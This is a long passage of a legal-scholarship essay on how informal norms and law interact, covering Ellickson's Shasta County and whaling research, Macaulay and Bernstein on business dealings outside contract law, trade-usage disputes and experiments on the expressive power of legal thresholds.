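Ellickson built a general theory on the study in his 1991 book, *Order without Law*. He began with five sources of the rules that control what people do, which the anthropologist Yngvesson lists in a review, *Beastly Neighbors*, as personal ethics, contracts, norms, the rules of organizations, and law. A rancher might mend a fence because his conscience bothers him, because he promised the farmer next door, because the neighbors will talk, because the cattlemen's association requires it, or because a judge has ordered him to. Several of these can apply at once, and the theory is about when norms have the most influence on what people do.

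Ellickson argues that norms work well in close-knit groups, where power is spread widely among members, information about who did what gets around easily, and people expect to go on dealing with each other. Two ranchers who share a fence for thirty years fit this description, unlike two drivers who collide on a highway.

His hypothesis is that members of close-knit groups develop norms that maximize the total welfare of the members. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, gives an earlier and more exact version in terms of wealth. For everyday problems, he expects a close-knit group to settle on norms that keep this sum as low as possible:

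total cost to members = transaction costs + deadweight losses

Transaction costs include the time and money people spend on bargaining and arguing. Deadweight losses are gains that members miss because a rule discourages them from doing something worthwhile. Shasta County's norms avoid most of both. They hold owners responsible for stray cattle, which gives ranchers more reason to mend fences that are worth mending. They also expect neighbors to forgive small losses, which avoids claims that would take more time and money to settle than the lost grass is worth.

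The hypothesis concerns the group's total welfare, so a norm could fit the hypothesis even if it left a few members worse off. It also doesn't count effects on people outside the group.

### The whalers' rules

Neighbors who share a fence are an easy case, so Ellickson also looked at whalers, who hunted at sea, far from any court. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a single whale could be worth several times what an average American family earned in a year. One ship might harpoon a whale, lose it, and find that another ship had killed it, so the crews needed a rule about who owned it.

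Ellickson says that whalers did not use three simple rules that would have worked badly. If a whale belonged to whoever had hold of the carcass, crews would have waited for others to do the dangerous part and then dragged the whale away. If it belonged to whoever killed it, crews would have had little reason to start a hunt they might not finish. Giving it to the first crew with a "reasonable prospect" of catching it would have been fairer, but crews would have kept arguing about what was reasonable.

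British whalers off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly placid. Their rule was that a whale belonged to a ship as long as a line connected the two (a "fast fish"), and that anyone could take it once it broke free (a "loose fish"). Sperm whales are faster and fight harder, so a rule that required keeping the line attached worked less well for hunting them. Crews hunting sperm whales tended to let the first ship to plant a harpoon keep its claim, with or without a line, as long as it stayed in fresh pursuit. Both rules rewarded the crew that did the hardest work and were easy to apply.

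Ellickson thinks the whalers were close-knit despite the distances. Most American captains came from a few small New England ports, where gossip about their conduct at sea could hurt them, and ships that met at sea often stopped to exchange news and letters. He also notes that American whalers went to court more often once the industry began to decline and they had less future business to protect. The theory predicts this change, though it is only a small piece of evidence.

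Ellickson's whaling example shows that legal text can sometimes record a group's informal norms. Much of what he knows about the whalers' rules comes from court reports. He counted a dozen British and American cases over the ownership of a carcass, and says that judges followed the whalers' customs whenever someone proved them. The law recorded these norms because the whales were valuable enough to sue over, while the grass a stray cow eats in Shasta County usually isn't.

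But the historian Robert Deal doubts that the record is accurate. His *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (2011) argues that the court in one leading case, *Swift v. Gifford*, misunderstood what whalers in the North Pacific did. Legal scholars then treated the court's opinion as proof that the whole fleet followed a single rule. According to Deal, the whalers of the Sea of Okhotsk had no universal rule and settled each dispute by common sense.

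The Greenland rule was also less tidy, according to *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, Deal's study of the British whaling industry. In 1812 the crew of a ship called the *Resolution* helped another ship, the *John*, chase a whale it had harpooned. The *John*'s harpoon came loose and the *Resolution* caught the whale. Under the rule it belonged to the *Resolution*, as the crew insisted. Their captain, William Scoresby, whose father was captain of the *John*, agreed about the rule but thought honor required them to give the whale up.

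Deal's evidence counts against the idea that close-knit groups settle on neat rules, but it supports the idea that they can keep order without a court. It also shows a risk in learning norms from judicial opinions, because a judge can get a custom wrong and later readers will repeat the mistake.

### One county, and the people outside the group

Some of the evidence from Shasta County is weak. Ellickson's sample was small, with twenty-eight landowners from one rural area, and it was not random. He looked for people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or fought over closing the range, and he concedes that they were probably older, better off and more active in local affairs than their neighbors. People also like to describe themselves as good neighbors. The court files and the insurance adjusters' memories are stronger evidence because they independently show that almost nobody sued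 or filed a claim.

Shasta County was less settled than a village where everyone has known each other from birth. Its population grew by 49 percent in the 1970s, and in 1981 it had the highest divorce rate in California. The finding is more impressive because the norms survived the arrival of so many newcomers, but it doesn't show that people in a Los Angeles apartment building behave the same way.

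Yngvesson asks who belonged to the close-knit group. Ranchers had known the local officials for years and had a strong association to lobby for them. Ranchette owners were mostly recent arrivals with few allies, and some ranchers thought they did not understand country life. When a ranchette owner quietly put up with damage from a rancher's herd, he may have been following a norm or may have known he would lose a dispute. She argues that Ellickson dismisses people like Heinz and Ellis as oddities when their quarrel was part of a larger struggle over whether traditional cattlemen would keep running the county.

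She also suggests that people may have put up with their losses because suing cost too much. Ellickson would partly agree, since the cost of using the law is part of his own explanation. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because ranchers did not file insurance claims either, and those cost little to make. Cost also doesn't explain why cattlemen in open range took responsibility for damage when nobody could have sued them successfully.

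Her point about unequal power is harder to answer. The theory assumes that power is spread widely within the group, but by her account it was unequal between ranchers and ranchette owners. A model that learned the county's norms from what people tolerated might learn some that the weaker side never agreed to.

People outside the group had even less protection. Two brothers, both traditional cattlemen, filed many small claims against motorists who had hit their cattle. Ellickson remarks that suing was more acceptable in these cases because the truckers among the motorists were strangers. Whalers' norms had a similar limit. In *The Irrelevance of Law*, a mostly admiring review of the 1991 book for *Reason*, the economist David Friedman points out that the whalers had good rules for dividing up whales but none for leaving enough of them alive. Whalers hunted one species after another almost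 to extinction. Friedman complains that the book doesn't explain where efficient norms come from. His own explanation is that a norm can start in a small group, even between two captains, and spread because the people who follow it prosper. A rule about dividing whales can spread this way, but a limit on hunting helps nobody until nearly everyone obeys it.

### Pigs and cattle on the frontier

The historian Peter Karsten tested the theory on more places and over a longer period. In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, he collected diaries, letters and court cases about straying animals from British settlements in North America, Australia and New Zealand between the seventeenth and early twentieth centuries.

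People in older settlements often behaved much like the residents of Shasta County. John Galbraith, a farmer in Ontario in the 1830s, complained in his diary that one neighbor's calves had damaged his orchard and that another neighbor had twice taken his horse and sleigh without asking. He asked for the calves to be removed and seems to have done nothing more. In New Zealand in 1867, the sheep rancher Charles Tripp wrote a stiff letter asking a neighbor to share the cost of a boundary fence. When the neighbor agreed, Tripp replied that he hoped to make the fencing trip pleasant.

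Disputes over livestock often went worse on new frontiers. A quarrel over pigs in Salem Village, Massachusetts, led to an accusation of witchcraft a few years later. In Ontario in 1842, a farmer shot a neighbor dead in an argument about cattle. In Sydney, John Bennett warned Gregory Blaxland about a sow that kept getting into his crops, and finally shot it. Blaxland sued, and the court awarded him the value of the sow minus the damage it had done to Bennett's crops. Two neighbors in Shasta County might have kept track of a similar debt in their heads.

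The worst failures were between settlers and the people already living there. In New Zealand, British settlers fenced their crops and let their cattle roam, while Māori farmers left their crops unfenced and tied up their cattle or drove them elsewhere. Each side thought the other was at fault when a cow got into the wheat. In 1852 a settler named Bayley asked his Māori neighbors to share the cost of a fence. They refused, so he left his wheat unfenced, and their cattle ate it. He injured some of the animals and would not pay for them, so the owners took goods from his house. Karsten thinks quarrels like this helped bring the two peoples to war in that region within a decade.

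He concludes that Ellickson's theory predicts the past much better than Coase's, but that it works best in mature settlements where neighbors share a culture. This limit does not weaken the theory much, because Ellickson claims only that close-knit groups develop good norms, and new arrivals on a frontier are not close-knit. Settlers and Māori each had their own norm, and the theory doesn't determine which should prevail when the two groups meet.

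Karsten's better objection is that many people simply behaved badly. He found many failed bargains among settlers in the first generation or two, and he argues that a theory built on sensible people pursuing their own interests will miss spite and pride. He doesn't say how common these failures were compared with disputes settled peacefully. His sources make it hard to tell, because a shooting would be reported in the newspaper while the return of a cow might not be recorded even in a diary.

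### Where the law did matter

Several critics think *Order without Law* is mistitled because law plays too large a part in the order it describes. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, argues that Ellickson counts as law only what lawyers know, such as the statutes on trespass. But law also created the ranchers' ownership of their land, the leases on which they grazed their cattle in summer, and the county itself. On this view, the neighbors still relied on law when they managed without lawyers.

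Ellickson's theory partly allows for this. As Yngvesson describes it, a close-knit group needs some basic rules from outside, legal or otherwise, that give people secure rights to trade and bargain over. So a farmer may rely on the law to know that the field is his, but he has to learn elsewhere that he should telephone about the cow and refuse the money.

The law also gave people a way to put pressure on each other. Ellickson says that residents resolved trespass disputes the same way whether an area was open or closed. But he adds that closing the range reduced the number of loose cattle, because traditional cattlemen feared having to pay motorists who hit the animals. They exaggerated how much a closure would change this liability. Fewer loose cattle meant fewer trespasses, so the law affected how often neighbors had disputes to settle.

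Landowners used the threat of a range closure to deal with trespassing cattle. When cattle kept getting into his alfalfa, John Woodbury telephoned his county supervisor, who could vote to close the range. He did not sue, and he made little use of the animal control officer. A supervisor could warn the cattlemen to control the offender or face a closure. Yngvesson takes such threats as a sign that neighborliness in the county always depended on law. That goes too far for the Mortons and the Shellworths, two ranching families known for apologizing promptly, but it fits hard cases like Woodbury's.

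Gossip did not trouble Frank Ellis, and complaining to the cattlemen's association did no good. In 1981 Caton told Ellis he would support closing the range at Oak Run unless Ellis fenced a dangerous three-mile stretch of road. Ellis put it off until his neighbors had filed their petition, then built the fence, at a cost of perhaps $10,000. Caton kept his side of the bargain and opposed the closure. By then Ellis's banks had begun to take his cattle. When he left the county that May, he had his men tear the fence down.

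## The case from business: contracts and trade rules that go unused

Studies of manufacturers, diamond dealers and grain merchants found that they, like the neighbors in Shasta County, settle most of their problems informally, often by rules that differ from the contracts they have signed. The neighbors could ignore the law partly because a stray cow seldom did much damage, but companies settle problems informally even though they trade in larger sums, employ lawyers and put their agreements in writing.

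### How Wisconsin firms made deals

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, drew on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. The interviews ranged from a 30-minute brush-off by a sales manager to six hours with a corporation's chief lawyer. Macaulay called his findings preliminary and warned that the sample might be biased. For example, 17 of the companies made machinery and none made food or textiles.

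Firms making a deal can plan what each side will do, what happens if a strike or fire gets in the way, what happens if one side performs badly, and whether a court could enforce the agreement. Macaulay thought businessmen took the most care over what each side would do and the least over enforcement.

Firms wrote detailed contracts for some deals. When the Empire State Building was sold for $65 million, more than 100 lawyers for 34 parties produced a 400-page contract. But for routine orders, firms relied on standard terms printed in small type on the backs of their forms. Macaulay wrote to about 6,000 manufacturers, and of the 1,200 or so that replied, 850 used standard terms of some kind.

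The forms that businesses exchanged often failed to produce an agreement. A buyer would send an order with its own terms on the back, and the seller would accept on a form with different terms. A clerk with hundreds of forms to check each day compared the goods and prices on the front and filed both. Ten of the twelve purchasing agents Macaulay interviewed said that the two sets of terms frequently conflicted, but they assumed they had a deal anyway. A large packaging manufacturer checked its orders from a few days in each of four years and found that 75 percent of those from 1953 and 59.5 percent of those from 1956 had failed to produce an agreement on terms or a contract. This was a risk for the firm because it printed customers' designs on the packaging and could not sell it to anyone else.

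In a requirements contract, a seller promises to supply as much of something as the buyer turns out to need. Wisconsin courts probably would not have enforced such contracts, but seven of the people Macaulay interviewed said their firms regularly used them. None of the seven thought the lack of a legal remedy made any difference, including three company lawyers who already knew the contracts were probably unenforceable.

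### Cancelled orders and telephone calls

Businessmen departed furthest from the law when something went wrong. Suppose a buyer orders 1,000 widgets at $1 each and then cancels. The seller has spent $300 on them and expected a profit of $200. Under contract law the buyer owes the seller $500, the money spent plus the lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel freely and pay only for the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel, which would be $300 at most. All seventeen salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations.

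When buyers cancelled orders, sellers did not claim the profit that the law gave them, which is an example of non-use. Business norms also differed from the law on whether cancelling was wrong. A lawyer with many industrial clients told Macaulay that they objected when he called a cancellation a breach of contract, because they saw cancelling as part of the relationship between buyer and seller.

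Sellers may have liked this rule less than buyers did. William Evan, who commented on Macaulay's paper in the same journal issue, thought it gave too little weight to differences in power. Car manufacturers, for instance, wrote contracts that left their parts suppliers with few or no legal rights. A supplier that lets a car company cancel may share a norm about cancellations, or it may just fear losing its largest customer.

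Firms handled disputes in much the same way. One purchasing agent said that you telephone the other man and deal with the problem, and don't read contract clauses to each other "if you ever want to do business again". Companies called in their lawyers only after the businessmen had failed to reach a settlement. Even then, some lawyers stayed in the background and kept their letterhead off the correspondence.

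Only five of the twelve purchasing agents and two of ten sales managers had ever been in a contract dispute where both sides had lawyers. None had been through a trial. A firm of more than 40 lawyers with a large commercial practice handled about six contract trials a year. Private contract cases made up 2,779 of the 58,293 civil actions filed in the federal trial courts in fiscal year 1961, or just under 5 percent. That percentage is weaker evidence than the interviews because it doesn't show how many disputes never reached a court.

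### Why firms avoided contract law, and when they used it

Macaulay argues that firms seldom needed the law. Most products were standard and easy to test, so there was little room for honest disagreement about quality. Businessmen also widely accepted that you keep your commitments and stand behind your product. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to 25 years, and a salesman whose factory delivered late had to face the angry customer himself. Some buyers sent suppliers graded report cards. News of bad conduct spread through trade associations and country clubs.

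Using the law could also do harm. Long negotiations over unlikely events could lose a sale. Some businessmen thought that a detailed contract signaled distrust and would lead the other side to do only what the contract required. A lawsuit brought legal fees, took weeks of managers' time, usually ended the relationship, and might bring in little money even if the firm won.

Firms did plan carefully when the work was complicated and would take years, or when a failure could be ruinous. Macaulay expected an airline to insist on enforceable promises from the company that built its planes. Contracts were also useful inside a firm. A sales manager could put a promise to a customer in writing and then use it to overrule the firm's engineers.

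The decision depended partly on which department made it. Sales departments disliked contracts because they got in the way of sales, and finance departments liked them because they limited risk.

Firms sued mainly when they had no relationship left to protect. Macaulay thought the business contract dispute that most often reached the appeal courts was probably a dealer's suit against a manufacturer that had ended his franchise. A car dealer like this still owed rent on his showroom and had tools that fit only one make of car. He would get no more cars from the manufacturer whether he sued or not.

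### Diamond dealers and the value of a good name

Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, found that New York's diamond dealers had built their own alternative to the courts, though they might seem to need courts more than most merchants. Diamonds are easy to steal and hard to value, and buyers often take a stone and promise to pay in 30 or 60 days. The rules of the New York Diamond Dealers Club made an oral agreement binding if it was sealed with the words "mazel and broche", which wish the parties luck and blessing. The club's 2,000 members had to bring their disputes with each other to its arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel anyone who went to court instead.

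Members submitted about 150 disputes a year. Most settled in a compulsory conciliation stage, and thirty to forty went to judgment. The arbitrators relied on trade custom, common sense, some Jewish law and, last of all, ordinary contract law. In one case, a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologize publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

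The club kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly. If he did not pay within ten working days, it posted his picture in the clubroom and told the twenty other diamond exchanges in the world federation. A dealer could lose his business this way faster than any court could collect the debt.

Bernstein thinks dealers avoided legal contracts mainly because of problems with the courts' remedies. A case in New York could take three years, and judges were reluctant to award lost profits, which they considered speculative. Meanwhile, a dealer with little spare cash might have to break promises to other people and damage his own reputation. Dealers also valued secrecy, which a lawsuit would end. Bernstein rejects the explanation that contracts cost too much to write, because dealers already filled out sales slips and invoices.

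She explains the dealers' honesty with a model from the economist Robert Sugden, a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma that neighbors face over trespass claims. Let *c* be what a dealer gives up by keeping a promise, *b* what he gains when the other dealer keeps his, and *p* the probability that they will deal again. If a dealer who cheats loses the other's cooperation from then on, keeping promises pays when

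*p* > *c* / *b*

Suppose a dealer could gain $10,000 by cheating another dealer, whose honesty in a future deal would be worth $25,000 to him. He does better to stay honest if the chance of another deal is above 40 percent. If he is about to retire and the chance is zero, he no longer has this reason to be honest.

Bernstein looked at trade with people outside the club to find out whether reputation or arbitration kept dealers honest. If arbitration mattered most, members should have charged outsiders more or demanded cash. Dealers insisted that they did neither and chose trading partners by reputation alone. Lawsuits between two nonmembers were also rare. This evidence is useful but rests largely on what dealers said about themselves. However, some dealers left a new club in Los Angeles partly because it offered no arbitration.

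The law mattered more when banks and other outsiders were involved. Dealers often handed stones to someone else to sell, and by trade custom the stones still belonged to the original owner. But if the person holding them went bankrupt, courts generally refused to apply the custom, and the owner could lose the stones to creditors. Dealers therefore began signing formal documents for some of these arrangements. By 1992 lawyers regularly appeared before the club's arbitrators, who had become more reluctant to depart from New York law.

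Even so, the diamond trade kept much of its independence. Credit Slips' *Commerce Without Law* (2017), which discusses a later book by Barak Richman, describes it as a profitable global market that had operated for decades largely without the state.

### Grain merchants and their two sets of rules

American commercial law is meant to reflect how merchants behave. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, lets judges look beyond a contract's written words to the customs of the trade, the parties' earlier dealings, and how they have carried out the current contract. If this approach worked, court opinions would be a good place to learn business norms.

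Bernstein's *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996) challenges this approach. She studied the National Grain and Feed Association (NGFA), which began arbitrating its members' disputes in 1896 and has published written opinions since 1902. The arbitrators come from the trade and know its habits far better than a judge would. Yet they were less willing than courts to consider those habits, and they did not let custom or past conduct change a written contract or the association's trade rules. *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work* (Bernstein, 2007) adds that they use unwritten custom mainly to fill gaps in the contract and trade rules. The system still operates, and under rules published in October 2025, three arbitrators with relevant experience hear each case (NGFA, 2025).

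She attributes this to merchants wanting different rules at different stages of a relationship. They begin with written terms that an outsider could apply. While they want to keep trading, they follow relationship-preserving norms, such as forgiving a short delay when the other side has made an honest effort. Each can judge the other's effort fairly well, but proving that effort to an arbitrator would be expensive, so they leave it out of the contract. If the relationship breaks down, neither has future business to protect, and each has a reason to distort the facts. They then want an arbitrator to apply an end-game norm, which is often just the written term.

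In an invented example, a grain seller's contract with a feed mill requires payment within ten days of delivery and charges $20 for each day after that. The mill usually pays on day 30. The seller could add $400 to each bill, but he makes a $2,000 profit on every load and wants the next order, so for six years he doesn't mention the charge. If he considers only the next order, not mentioning the charge is worthwhile when it raises the chance of getting that order by more than 20 percentage points.

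Then the mill's new owner switches to a competitor and pays for the last load on day 70. The seller now demands the full late charge for 60 days, or $1,200. This is consistent with his earlier patience, which he gave in exchange for future orders that will no longer come.

Arbitrators who followed the grain association's approach would award him the $1,200. A court applying the Code might decide that six years of accepted payments had made day 30 the real deadline, and award him $800 for 40 days. Bernstein's main concern is that such a ruling, though meant to honor merchants' flexibility, would make other sellers less flexible. If they can lose their written rights by being lenient, they have a reason to object to the first late payment.

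### Why the record contains the rule for the end

Suppose the seller in this example delivered 150 loads, the mill paid late for all of them, and the seller filed a complaint only about the last. The only published opinion would concern that load and would hold that payment was due on day ten. The arbitrators might mention the earlier late payments, since the mill would probably raise them in its defense, but only to explain that they did not change the result. A reader could easily conclude that grain sellers insist on payment within ten days, though this one had insisted only once in 150 deliveries.

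In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, Bernstein (2001) found that a significant share of the cases before one cotton tribunal seemed to be between parties who did not intend to trade again. Mills told her that they tried to settle first. One said it would take a merchant to arbitration only for something as serious as failing to deliver the cotton and not making up for it.

Public courts receive a similarly unusual set of cases. Macaulay's colleague Lawrence Friedman found that contract cases in Wisconsin's supreme court rarely involved important commercial deals. Since about 1900, most had involved marginal businesses or family money.

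The diamond club left readers even less to learn from, because its arbitrators did not write down their reasons. Someone who read every New York court opinion on diamonds would find disputes over bankruptcies and procedure, but little about the thirty to forty cases a year that the club decided. The grain association publishes its opinions, but they are private documents and not normally part of legal text.

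Courts that apply the Code leave a fuller record, since their opinions may describe years of earlier dealings. But a judge may treat a favor as a term of the contract, and a model trained on the opinion could then mistake the favor for an obligation. Some arbitrators outside the grain trade also rely on custom. Replying to Bernstein in *Commercial norms, commercial codes, and international commercial arbitration*, Drahozal points out that the International Chamber of Commerce requires its arbitrators to consider relevant trade customs. He found much less support in international arbitration for relying on the parties' own earlier dealings.

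His evidence therefore supports Bernstein on cases like the late payments, but counts against her on customs that a whole trade shares. Bernstein concedes that strict reading may suit the grain trade because of some of its features. According to Gillette (2004), defenders of the Code say she has at most found that relying on custom works worse under some conditions. Bernstein later questioned how many trades have the settled customs that the Code assumes.

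### Whether the handshake depends on the contract

A different objection is that informal dealing works because the parties could still turn to the law. A seller can be patient if he knows he could sue, and a buyer may pay because he knows the seller could. Macaulay noticed that legal rights could affect a negotiation even when nobody mentioned them, since demanding what both sides accept as a right is different from "begging for a favor". Even the diamond club relied on courts, which upheld its members' agreement to arbitrate and could enforce the club's awards.

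Bernstein's theory is compatible with part of this objection. In the 2007 report, the buyer who forgives late deliveries wants to keep his right to strict performance in case a seller takes advantage of him. On this view, written terms help support the leniency that seems to replace them. The disagreement is over how much leniency would remain without an enforceable contract.

The scarcity of lawsuits doesn't show whether the law affects how people do business. They may rarely sue because the law is irrelevant to them, or because the threat of a lawsuit works so well that nobody has to carry it out.

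The size of informal settlements is stronger evidence that firms did not bargain mainly with the law in mind. If they had, a buyer who cancelled an order should usually have paid something toward the seller's lost profit, but the purchasing agents in Wisconsin expected to pay nothing for it. Their requirements contracts are better evidence still, because firms kept using them even though a court probably would not have enforced the promise. But the seven people who described these contracts may have underestimated how much they relied on the law for other things, such as collecting payment for goods already delivered.

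Bernstein's comparison of club members with outsiders helps show how much the club's arbitration mattered, but it provides little evidence about the law as a whole. Although outsiders had no automatic right to that arbitration, they could still sue in the ordinary courts.

A better test would follow the same firms before and after a court unexpectedly ruled that a standard clause in their contracts was unenforceable. If sellers then demanded cash, raised prices or stopped forgiving delays, the clause had been supporting their informal dealings. If nothing changed, future business and reputation were probably enough without it. Researchers could also study firms that are about to leave a trade while the law stays the same. If those firms start breaking promises that a court would enforce, the prospect of future orders had kept them honest more than the threat of a lawsuit had.

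## The case that law and norms shape each other

Ellickson and Bernstein mostly treated law and norms as separate sets of rules and asked which one people followed. Other scholars doubt that the two are so separate. Judges rely on norms when they decide what the law requires, norms can change after a legislature acts, and couples who never go to court may still divide their property roughly as a judge would have. The more often these things happen, the more a reader could learn about social life from legal text.

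### The reasonable person

In the 1830s an Englishman named Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land, near cottages owned by a man named Vaughan. People warned Menlove for weeks that it could catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had done his honest best and should not have to pay for having poor judgment. The court disagreed and held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

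Courts in common-law countries still decide most accident cases by a version of this test. People are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances. No statute sets how long a grocer may leave spilled milk on the floor, so in an American trial jurors usually decide, drawing on what they and their neighbors expect of shops.

A defendant can also offer evidence that he did what everyone else in his trade does, which helps him but does not settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather reports that had sent other tugs into shelter. The trial judge thought that radios had become almost universal on coastal tugs. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand found no general custom, because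 only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left it to their crews. He held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

The two opinions contain information about tugboats in 1928, but the judges described the custom differently from the same evidence. Hand also refused to let the custom decide the case. Most owners did not supply radios, though someone might infer from the result that they did.

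We can learn less from jury trials, because jurors normally announce only who won and how much money they awarded. Suppose a customer slips on milk that has been on the floor for twenty minutes, and the jury gives her $30,000. The jurors may have thought that staff should check the aisles every ten minutes, or they may have disliked the manager. If the store appeals, the judges mainly ask whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict. They might uphold it, and also uphold another jury's verdict for a store that left a spill for twenty-five minutes. A reader of many such opinions would learn that stores should clean up spills fairly soon, but not how soon shoppers expect them to.

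This weakens Nay's argument that courts have explained what counts as reasonable in case after case. Judges do explain their decisions when they sit without a jury, and nearly all English accident cases are tried that way, so the problem is worst in the United States. A model might fill in the missing judgment from what it has learned elsewhere, a possibility the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel has tested by experiment.

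### Trade customs that merchants could not agree on

American commercial law relies on custom more openly. Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, wanted courts to read contracts as merchants do. *Custom in the Courts* (Bernstein, 2015) describes the Code's method, which is to have courts consider "usage of trade", a practice followed so regularly in a place or trade that people are justified in expecting it. Judges can use it to decide what a word means, how long a "reasonable time" is, or whether goods are of acceptable quality. Written terms officially take priority over usages, but courts often let a usage qualify a written term as long as it does not "totally negate" it. A seller who promised 500 tons might therefore satisfy the contract with 480 if the court found that the trade treated such figures as approximate.

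The Code doesn't list these customs. It assumes that they exist and that courts can find them. Bernstein tested the first assumption in a 1999 study of the American hay, grain and feed, textile and silk trades in the early twentieth century. Merchants in these trades repeatedly made similar deals with each other over many years, so settled customs should have been easy to find. Each trade's association also tried to write down the trade's customs as rules for its arbitrators, which would have been quick if everyone had known them.

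Most merchant groups that tried to write down their trade rules took years to do it. Bernstein (2018) recalls in *The Myth Of Trade Usages* that the hay merchants could not agree on what a bale was. A large bale in New York was different from a large bale in the West, and some merchants defined bales by size while others went by weight. They also needed a deadline for requesting certain freight charges. When one merchant suggested "a reasonable time", others ridiculed him and proposed alternatives including fifteen days and nine months.

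The textile merchants had worked within three blocks of lower Manhattan for over thirty years, yet they disagreed about the meaning of "first quality". They argued for eighteen years before they issued 39 pages of rules, and disputes over the main terms took another twenty years to start dying down. Even the two-by-four, a favorite example of a custom that everyone knows, had no single size. Lumber dealers knew that the board did not measure two inches by four, but its actual size depended on the region, whether the wood was wet or dry, and whether the buyer was at the mill or the lumberyard. The dealers finally asked the federal government to set a standard, which it did in 1964.

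These debates may exaggerate the disagreement. People on a rules committee have little reason to argue about customs they all accept, and a custom can be settled in Chicago even if New York has a different one. Bernstein did find a few local customs and some vague ones, such as that hay should not smell bad. She says her findings may not be extensive enough to disprove the Code's assumptions.

Her survey of the grain and feed trade around Amarillo, Texas, in the late 1990s is harder to dismiss, because it covered one trade in one place. Seventy-two percent of the traders said they expected others to follow unwritten practices, but none could give an example at first. After further questions, 65 percent gave one. Half of these examples were already in the trade's written rules, and most of the others were sayings such as "My word is my bond". The traders did not even agree on what the common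 shipping term FOB ("free on board") stood for. About a third said "fee on board" and a fifth said "freight on board".

People can have a custom without being able to name it. Many people who follow rules about how close to stand to a stranger, for example, would struggle to state them. But a court needs someone to state the custom, and so does anyone who hopes to learn it from the court's opinion.

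Bernstein also examined how parties proved customs in the cases that a legal digest listed under the Code's trade-usage provision from 1970 to 2007. In just over half of the trials where a court found a custom, the only evidence was testimony from the parties or their employees. Expert witnesses testified in at most 31.5 percent of these trials. No one in any of the cases offered statistics on how often merchants followed the alleged practice.

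In a 1974 Montana case, the court had to decide whether dealers in used farm machinery customarily gave warranties. An employee of the dealer in the case, who had worked with farm machinery for forty years, said that dealers did not customarily warrant used combines. Another employee testified that the dealer's own policy, which was to split repair costs on newer models and promise nothing more, was pretty much standard in the business. The court found that this was the custom. A model that learned about the trade from this case would be relying on two employees of the dealer, which stood to gain from that finding.

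Llewellyn had foreseen the problem. He expected a witness chosen by the seller to be the seller's "man". An early draft of the Code therefore called for merchant experts to decide such questions, but the final version left them out.

### Approval on either side of a legal line

Law can also influence norms, though this is hard to prove. If smokers get more dirty looks after a city bans smoking in parks, the ban may have caused them, or a health campaign may have caused both the ban and the looks. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, avoided this problem by running experiments on 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. Their 2021 working paper reports the British and Chinese experiments in detail, with about 5,800 participants.

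They used laws that set a numerical threshold, such as a minimum drinking age of 18. A customer aged 17 years and 11 months is hardly less mature than one aged 18 years and 1 month, so without the law people would have no reason to think much worse of a shopkeeper who sold alcohol to the younger one. If approval of the sale is sharply lower for customers just under 18 than for those just over, the law is probably the cause.

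Participants read short scenarios about five such laws. Each person saw one version of each scenario, with the behavior slightly on the legal or the illegal side, and rated the behavior on a four-point scale from "very socially appropriate" to "very socially inappropriate". To measure the norm rather than personal opinion, the researchers offered money for predicting other people's answers. They selected a fifth of the participants and paid each £30 if their answer to one randomly chosen scenario matched the most common answer. In another version of the task, participants guessed the most common opinion in a group that had already answered.

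The researchers scored the answers from +1 to −1, with neighboring answers about 0.67 apart. The table shows how much the average score fell between the closest legal and illegal versions, across the three main British samples.

| Scenario | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | One month above the limit | One month below | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a young customer | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
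| Bringing in undeclared cash | €9,900 | €10,100 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

A fall of 1.0 is one and a half steps on the four-point scale, which is large for a two-month difference in age. The driving laws had weaker effects. Among British students, the effect of the speed limit was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for approval falling gradually with speed anyway.

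The exceptions were different among 248 students in China. The limits on speed and undeclared cash had the strongest effects there, and the drink-driving limit had no clear effect. In *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023) ran similar experiments with more than 4,000 people in Texas and Florida. The Texans rated four kinds of behavior much lower once they crossed the legal line: selling alcohol to a minor, letting a minor into a casino, paying less than the minimum wage, and giving too little parental leave. The line again mattered less for drunk driving and speeding. Goerges and colleagues also varied the race or sex of the people in the scenarios, which changed the effect of the law in only one of twelve cases. The exception was the legal age for having a gun, which mattered more when a Black father gave his son a gun than when a white father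 did.

To check whether any prominent number would have had the same effect, Lane and colleagues gave another 1,554 British participants scenarios that also mentioned an unofficial limit, such as a petition to raise the motorway speed limit to 75 mph. In seven of ten tests, the ratings did not change significantly at the unofficial number. The change was as large as at the legal limit in only one test, which was about drink-driving.

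These are strong experiments, but they don't show that law creates norms. People would presumably object to selling whiskey to a ten-year-old even if no statute mentioned it. The scenarios also reminded participants of the law and described someone who knowingly broke it. Outside an experiment, many people have only a rough idea of the law, and even knowing it may not change the norm. Most landowners in Shasta County knew whether their range was open or closed and held cattle owners responsible either way.

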